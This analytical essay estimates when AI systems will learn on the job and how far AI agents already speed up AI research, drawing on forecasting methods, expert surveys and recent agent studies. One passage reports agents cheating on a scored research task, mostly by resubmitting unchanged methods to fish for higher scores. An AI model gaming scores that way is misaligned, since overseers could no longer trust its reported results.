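A language model stops learning when its training ends. Developers partly get around this by letting the model write notes and reread them later, but its weights stay the same. A new employee is much better at learning on the job. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said the people Sutskever hires at his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), are probably net productive within six months.

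That suggests a test. A company puts the system in an office job it wasn't trained for and gives it the instructions and corrections a new employee would get. The system succeeds if, within six months, it does the job clearly better than the same model working from notes alone, keeps its older skills, and can repeat this in several different jobs. The comparison with notes matters because a working system has to beat its best rival. No publicly known system seems to have passed such a test by October 2026. (If notes turn out to be good enough, people may stop caring about the question before anyone answers it.)

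When the wait began is debatable. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network can abruptly forget what it has learned when it trains on something new. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published a well-known partial remedy, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In 2022 ChatGPT gave offices a model worth teaching. The wait so far is therefore 37, 9 or 4 years, depending on the starting date.

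### Past lags

In reference-class forecasting, the simplest method, forecasters find similar past cases and assume that the new one will go like them. By the stricter set of dates, the seven deep-learning ideas in the earlier table had a median lag of 6 years. But all seven worked, so we also have to include ideas that haven't worked yet. Four candidates, with their waits so far, are spiking networks (29 years, counted from a 1997 paper by Wolfgang Maass), neural Turing machines (12 years), capsule networks (9 years) and learning on the job itself (9 years, counted from 2017).

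Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the lags from shortest to longest. Each time an idea works, it multiplies the share still waiting by

1 − (ideas that worked at that age) / (ideas known to have waited that long)

| Idea that worked | Lag in years | Ideas known to have waited that long | Share still waiting afterwards |
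|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 11 | 91% |
| Attention | 3 | 10 | 82% |
| Learning from human preferences | 5 | 9 | 73% |
| Diffusion models | 6 | 8 | 64% |
| Backpropagation | 13 | 4 | 48% |
| LSTM | 14 | 3 | 32% |
| Mixture of experts | 26 | 2 | 16% |

Including four ideas that have not yet worked raises the median wait from 6 years to 13. After 9 years, 64% of ideas are still waiting, and that share halves by year 14. An idea that has already waited 9 years therefore has a 50% chance of working within the next five years and a 75% chance within the next 17.

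Those odds depend on only three old successes and leave out the ideas that everyone has forgotten. Suppose there were nine such ideas, stated about 30 years ago and still not working. The chance of success within 17 years would then fall from 75% to 23%. Only 38% of ideas would work within 26 years of being stated, roughly what we would expect if half of them needed 42 years or more. Nine is an invented number, but the real one could easily be larger.

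The method also estimates how long one particular idea will take to work, while the question in the example is when any idea will produce a system that learns on the job. With several independent ideas to try, the first success should come sooner than we would expect from the odds for any single idea.

Wider reference classes give longer waits. In a 2021 report on when to expect artificial general intelligence, which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person for no more money, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed 11 ambitious projects in science and technology that succeeded. Their median time to completion was 75 years. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson appears to have added that even some of the best examples of quick, dramatic progress took over 50 years on average, and that this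 list omits the many failed projects.

Davidson also used data on famous mathematical conjectures. An unsolved conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in the next year, which implies a median wait of 118 years. He considers these his best data but also his least relevant, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Learning on the job is a narrower goal than AGI and should probably be grouped with the deep-learning ideas, but this grouping is a judgement, and it has already changed the estimate several-fold.

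### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that an advance arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Laplace's rule of succession estimates it from nothing but the number of failures. The rule starts by treating every hazard rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each year of failure then makes the high rates less plausible. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

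1 / (n + 2)

and the chance of waiting at least m more years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … = (n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

This equals one half when m is n + 1, so the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far. If we count from 2017, learning on the job has a 1-in-11 chance of arriving in the next year, and the median further wait is 10 years. It has a 25% chance of arriving within about 3 years and a 25% chance of taking more than 30.

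Davidson applied the rule to AGI, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, as one failed attempt. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. He doesn't believe the 20%, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The results also depend on the unit of time. The 91% becomes 99% if an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, and 83% if it lasts two years.

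His remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, by looking at how hard similar projects were. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. The chance for the next year becomes

1 / (N + n/v)

where v says how quickly failures should change one's mind. Davidson prefers a v of 0.5 to 1. With v at 1, the first N − 1 years have a 50% chance of containing a success, which gives a simple formula:

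median further wait = years already waited + median wait expected at the start

Laplace's rule is the special case where the median wait expected at the start is one year. For learning on the job, we can instead use a median of 13 years, based on the deep-learning ideas, or the 42 years that the nine forgotten ideas would imply.

| Clock starts | Years waited | Laplace: chance next year | Laplace: median further wait | If 13 years expected | If 42 years expected |
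|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 37 | 2.6% | 38 years | 50 years | 79 years |
| 2017 | 9 | 9.1% | 10 years | 22 years | 51 years |
| 2022 | 4 | 16.7% | 5 years | 17 years | 46 years |

Under Laplace's rule, counting the years of failure from 2022 instead of 1989 cuts the estimated median wait by a factor of almost eight. If we initially expected to wait 42 years, the same change cuts the estimate by less than half, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

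Davidson found the same for AGI. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 50, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.7% with a 1650 start (roughly when philosophers began trying to turn reasoning into symbols), 12% with a 1956 start and 19% with a 2000 start. If the first-year chance was 1 in 1,000, all three starts give between 1.2% and 1.5%. He favours about 1 in 300, which gives 4%.

A calendar year may also be the wrong unit, since the field now does far more work in a year than it did in 1989. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute of the largest training run, as one attempt. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. In the running example, compute doubled about 13 times from 1989 to 2010 and 32 times from 2010 to 2026. Laplace's rule then gives a median of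 46 further doublings, which would take 23 years at the recent pace, compared with 38 years when counting calendar years.

After weighting these versions, Davidson settled on an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of his work, calls the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. That objection is weaker if we estimate the expected wait instead, because someone who can't say how likely success was in the first year may still have a view on whether the problem looked like ten years' work or a hundred.

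The more serious weakness is that the method takes no account of signs of progress. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose, and says that this makes his near-term figures for AGI too high. The method can also give figures that are too low. In 2008, applying Laplace's rule from Fukushima's 1980 paper onwards would have given a median of 29 more years for convolutional networks to succeed and a 12% chance that they would do so within four, which is when AlexNet arrived. The hazard rate was close to zero while chips and pictures were missing and rose sharply when they became available, but the rate given by the formula can only decline slowly.

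Davidson tested models with several steps, where the yearly chance of success starts low, peaks and then falls. After a few decades, their estimates are within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This agreement holds only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps are left.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research group, published an interactive model in 2018 to estimate how much is left to discover in AI, based on a list of the major technical insights in the field's history. According to a review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, the model includes discoveries judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user estimates what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model extends the line to calculate when the rest will arrive.

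If k insights arrived over T years and they make up a share s of the total, the number still missing is k(1 − s)/s. Insights arrive at a rate of k/T a year, so

wait = T × (1 − s) / s

The number k cancels. (The real list includes some insights from before 1945, so in the actual model it cancels only roughly.) Somebody could spend months improving the list and barely change the forecast, while a different guess for s changes it completely. With T at 81 years, from 1945 to 2026:

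| Share of insights already found | Further wait |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4 years |
| 90% | 9 years |
| 80% | 20 years |
| 50% | 81 years |
| 10% | 729 years |

Instead of guessing a single share, a user can assume a Pareto distribution for the total, in which the chance that the total is more than x times the number found so far is x^(−α). When α is 1, the chance of waiting more than w further years is T/(T + w). This is Laplace's rule again, with the years since 1945 counted as failures, so the list of insights adds almost nothing to the estimate.

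Smaller values of α give far longer waits. Epoch AI's reading of the model gives AGI an 8% chance by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100 and a median date after the year 3000. Those figures fit an α of about 0.23, which implies a 50% chance that the total needed is more than 20 times what people have found so far. Nobody has evidence for such a number. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%.

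Epoch AI also points out that the straight line could be wrong in either direction. Insights may come more slowly if researchers have already found the easy ones, or faster now that the field is larger.

The seven ideas in the table of lags appeared over 44 years, about one every six years. If learning on the job, the running example, needs one more idea of that size, the idea might appear around 2032 and would then take time to get working. If it needs three, the last might appear around 2045. If it needs none, only the engineering is left. Experts disagree about how many ideas it needs, and counting past ideas can't settle the disagreement.

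### Compute thresholds

Other forecasters estimate how much computing the human brain does and predict that machines will match people once they can do as much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. The best-known modern version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimates how much compute is needed to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford to train one, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

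The anchors are far apart. Davidson's report estimates that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years of life, and that redoing evolution would take 10^41. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 in 2020. If compute doubles every six months from there, the waiting-time formula gives less than a year to reach the lifetime anchor and 29 years, until 2049, to reach the evolution anchor. Cotra's range was wider, from 10^24 to 10^52. She weighted the possibilities and got a median of around 2050.

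By the same calculation, a brain running at 10^15 operations a second does about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in an employee's first six months. One H100, a chip from 2022, has a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it could do as many in the same time. Karpathy's 2026 rerun of GPT-2 cost $3 an hour per chip. At that price, six months of non-stop use comes to about $13,000, which is less than a new office employee earns in that time in most rich countries.

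On this estimate, the hardware threshold passed in 2022, and the method's predicted date was four years ago. The brain estimate could be too low by a factor of 100 or more, in which case six months would cost at least $1.3 million and the hardware would still be too expensive. If the estimate is roughly right, people already have affordable hardware but still lack the method.

Compute thresholds are still useful for choosing a starting date. Davidson included 2000 among his starting dates because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. The year 2022 can be used the same way here, and it gives the shortest waits in the hazard table.

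Some models estimate separate dates for the other ingredients. One in Epoch AI's review forecasts when people will be able to copy a human brain in software by estimating when the last of four ingredients will arrive: fast enough computers, a project with enough money to buy them, good enough brain scans, and enough neuroscience to use the scans. The median forecast is 2064. The structure is sensible, but the dates for the ingredients are largely one person's guesses, and the model treats the ingredients as independent although progress on one would probably speed up another.

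### What experts expect

Of the experts, Sutskever has most directly answered the question in the running example. When Patel asked him in the November 2025 interview how long it would take to build a system that can learn as well as a human, he said 5 to 20 years, which means 2030 to 2045. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", because models don't generalise from what they learn as reliably as people do. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

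Karpathy, in his interview with Patel a month earlier, estimated about a decade. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued instead in 2025 that researchers had already made the necessary breakthroughs. In the insights model, McGrew's view corresponds to a 100% share of the necessary insights already found, and Sutskever's to a lower share.

All three know far more about the state of the work than any formula can include, but they also have interests that could bias their estimates. SSI plans to find the missing piece, so Sutskever would have trouble explaining the company to investors if nothing were missing or the search were likely to take 50 years. He also didn't say how sure he was of his range.

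Surveys avoid relying on one person, but they usually ask about AGI. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported results from LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system has to outperform strong professionals across mainly non-physical occupations, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times what human labour costs.

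The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds only in the late 2050s. A system that good at every office job would presumably have to learn on the job, so that ability should arrive no later, and possibly much earlier.

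On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the predicted dates are earlier for easier targets. The median forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, was June 2028 in a copy of the site from June 2026 and September 2027 in one from July. For a stricter version, the median in 2026 copies ranges from November 2030 to the autumn of 2032.

A median forecast leaves out most of what the experts think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Finding the right expert would therefore remove only about half of that variation.

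### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some well-known forecasts gave dates that were too early. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. According to The Decoder, Metaculus forecasters at one point expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but the question was still open that summer. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 11 December 2026 in a copy from December 2024. In June 2026, the median was still two years away.

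Other forecasts were too late. In early 2020, the Metaculus forecast for the same question was around 2051, about 25 years after January 2026. Cotra moved her median from around 2050 to 2040 within two years of publishing her report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's 2025 finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

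People who forecast next year's elections well may have no special skill at estimating when the next deep-learning advance will come. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about three groups of forecasters, all chosen for their records on near-term events. It adds that the members of one group, Samotsvety, are particularly interested in AI and may have expected more from it to begin with.

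Forecasts also move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and finds that they mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again between January and April 2026. If they all react to the same few product launches, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

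Judgement also tends to give earlier dates than explicit models. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts, mostly from 2022 or earlier, the weighted median was 2045 for judgements and 2089 for models. The forecasters may know something that the models leave out, or they may be too impressed by recent results. The record supports both explanations. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, while dates for broad abilities have been both too early and too late, so we couldn't infer much about the running example from a good record on benchmarks.

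### A combined estimate for learning on the job

Combining the methods requires some arbitrary choices. We give half the weight to the hazard table, counting its nine combinations of starting date and expected wait equally. These already include the evidence from past lags. We give the other half to Sutskever's range, which is now 4 to 19 years away. We assume he meant it to have an 80% chance of containing the true date, with the probability following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy's decade falls near the middle of this range. Neither counting insights nor compute thresholds gives a usable date, apart from the 2022 starting date.

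This estimate gives a 25% chance that a system passes the test by 2032, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 75% chance by 2056. It doesn't account for AI systems speeding up the research. Each of the other rows changes one choice.

| Version | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 6 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| Clock starts in 2022 only | 5 years | 10 years | 22 years |
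| Clock starts in 1989 only | 7 years | 14 years | 53 years |
| Laplace's rule only | 5 years | 9 years | 19 years |
| 42 years expected at the start | 7 years | 14 years | 57 years |
| All weight on Sutskever's range | 6 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| All weight on the hazard table | 8 years | 27 years | 95 years |

The early end of the estimate varies little between versions. Each gives a 25% chance within five to eight years, so a company or government that would need to prepare for such a system can use that figure without first deciding which method is best.

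The late end of the estimate depends most on how much weight Sutskever's view gets. Shifting all the weight from his view to the hazard table moves the 75% point from 13 years to 95, a much larger change than comes from varying the starting date or the number of forgotten failures. His range is short because he believes he can see roughly what is missing, while the hazard table has a long tail because it allows for the possibility that nobody can. If he meant his range to have only a 50% chance of being right, the 75% point on his view alone would move from 13 years to 19, which is closer to the hazard table's.

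## What changes when AI systems run the experiments

The estimate for learning on the job leaves out a change in who does the research. AI companies now use agents, which are language models that can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Agents won't speed up every part of a wait equally. If they make a share p of it s times faster and leave the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

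If half of the wait for an idea to work is trial and error, and agents run the trials ten times faster, the wait shrinks to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original length, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant trials would only halve the wait, because the other half would take as long as before, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

| Share of the wait that is trial and error | Trials 3 times faster | Trials 10 times faster | Instant trials |
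|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

A 1.8-fold speed-up would cut the 12-year median for learning on the job to between six and seven years, although Sutskever may already have allowed for AI help when he gave his range.

The share of the wait spent on trial and error varies a lot between past ideas. Of the 32 years from Fukushima's paper to AlexNet, only the last three came after both the chips and the pictures were available. If agents had run trials ten times faster in those three years, the wait would still have been more than 29 years. By contrast, 25 months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and the announcement of o1. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that time went on trial and error, but if it was three quarters, the same speedup would have cut the wait to about eight months.

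The formula also assumes that the stages of a wait happen one after another, so it overstates the gain if researchers look for the right settings while they wait for faster chips.

### Small trials and full-size runs

An agent can write code faster than a person, but the training run takes as long as before. The diffusion model of 2020 needed 10.6 hours to train on small photographs. If a researcher spent eight hours writing each new version, an agent that wrote it instantly would make each trial only 1.75 times faster. Running several versions at once helps, but takes more chips. A full-size run is even harder to shorten, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

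Companies already use most of their research chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Agents also need chips, and the same paper quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

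An episode at OpenAI suggests that the company has more experiments to try than chips to run them on. In August 2026 it restricted work on a new model, Astra, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently had other runs ready. If so, AI agents that only supply more experiments won't help much. They would have to choose better experiments or get the same answers from smaller ones.

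Barnett's figures on the cost of past inventions give some hope for smaller ones, since the Transformer's inventors needed only one machine with eight graphics processors. But gains in small models often fail to carry over to large ones, so somebody still has to pay for a test at large scale. Nobody has a good estimate of how far extra labour can make up for a lack of compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues mention one inconclusive attempt to measure this.

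### Repeating known improvements

Volunteers compete to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the successive records into a test for agents. Each agent got the code of one record and had to match the next. The score was

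share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it scored 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvements on average. Some agents got one or more of three hints, which were an outline of the new code, a description of the change in words, and a short paper about it. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering 46% with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it wrote faulty code when it attempted a complicated change.

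The agents did much worse when they had to build on their own work. Starting from the first record and using all the hints, the best agent recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second, and none of the third.

These agents had something close to hindsight, because their hints described what would work, but they still missed more than half of the gain. An agent like that would be a poor judge of new ideas, because it would often report that a good idea had failed when the fault was in its own code.

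The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better at related tasks. In one of these, CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than the speedrun because the model starts with working code.

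Agents have also begun to tune small language models unaided. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples from 2026. In Karpathy's "autoresearch", an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small Transformer and tests each change. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over settings for the GPT-2 contest, and reports that its agents beat the human result it used for comparison. Others can easily check the company's claim by measuring training speed.

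The contest has already produced one important idea, the optimiser Muon, which Moonshot AI later adapted for a model with a trillion weights. People rather than AI systems invented Muon, but its history shows that trials that use little compute can sometimes lead to new ideas as well as better settings.

### Two tests on whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer a research question that had no automatic score. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other about detecting when the data in a table has changed in a way that could mislead a model. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed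 the agent's papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to detecting changed data, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could work. If all six approaches were sound but each had a 10% chance of succeeding in such a quick test, all six would still fail 53% of the time. The agent had over 100 hours left to test them properly.

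The agents also had a model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used better data but ran out of money after two days and failed in much the same ways.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers could have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the faults the reviewers described are plain enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

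Agents did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and share their scores.

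For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to each spend up to eight hours on an idea of their own, and together these ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

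Most of the agents' advantage probably came from running so many trials, so it doesn't show that they had better ideas. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 that were scored. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs.

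The agents mostly used familiar methods. For example, 98% of their proposals for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a technique from 2023. Repeated trials can also produce a higher score by luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score.

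In another test, agents built on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they had raised its score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents could change only the training data, and the team, which includes Anthropic staff, checked only the ten behaviours. But the result suggests agents can do some useful tuning on a large commercial model too.

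The two studies used the same Claude model, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after half an hour, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a result was good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where work is hard to check, agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

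Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work, because testing for them takes long runs. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, as Wen's earlier team did with published papers.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

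Anthropic said the same month that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these percentages on ratings by its own models. Outsiders can't check either company's figures because both are self-reported, and the figures can't be compared because the companies define their measures differently.

They also measure activity more than progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code were a third of the work and everything else took as long as before, that would make the work as a whole 1.4 times faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company has had this problem, because people couldn't review code quickly enough as Claude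 wrote more of it.

Survey estimates of how much AI speeds up the whole job vary widely. Technical workers told METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly four times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cautions that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also notes that research could speed up substantially before AI systems can do all of it.

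### Could the speed-up feed itself?

Better models might help researchers build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom work at METR or at universities, asked when this would make progress keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the first to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They define capability as e^ECI, where ECI is Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, which makes the third term about 6.5. The second term has to be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each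 point has added 9% since coding agents arrived.

On these figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index, which multiplies research effort by 1.9. But researchers need three times the effort to achieve the next tripling just as fast, so the rest of the increase has to come from more people and chips.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty. The 9% comes from engineers' reported gains, and Cunningham and colleagues say that it has been rising. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the estimates they list for leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold. A 2.5-fold rate would raise the threshold to 18%, and a 10-fold rate would lower it to 7%, which is below the current estimate of 9%. So the calculation can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough, though their central figures suggest that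 it isn't.

Even a loop that is strong enough could stop after a short spurt. Suppose a model's efficiency A depends on two parts whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If agents improve only the second part, A can never rise above A₁, again because of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. That would be a serious limit, because most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in language models came from switching to a new architecture.

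Anthropic is more optimistic. According to The Decoder, it thinks energy or chip shortages are unlikely to stop the trend, since it sees no flattening so far. Companies could also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Does this shorten the wait for a new idea?

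Good evidence shows that agents speed up work on known ideas, but there is no evidence yet that they have shortened the time from a new idea to a working system. The speedrun agents repeated or tuned an existing recipe, and Chen and colleagues' agents mostly adapted published methods. Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing new ideas, but their agents failed.

A fair test of whether lags have shortened has to give older and newer ideas the same amount of time to work, and ideas from early 2026 won't have had even two years until 2028. A single famous idea from 2026 that worked within months wouldn't settle the question, because any recent idea that has already worked must have had a short lag.

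Agents might have shortened the wait for diffusion models to work, but choosing the wrong measure could have stopped them. An agent could have trained every version in Ho and colleagues' comparison, one after another, in under three days on their hardware, including the one combining two changes that helped only together. In 2015, however, it would probably have ranked the versions by likelihood and so rejected the one that produced the best images.
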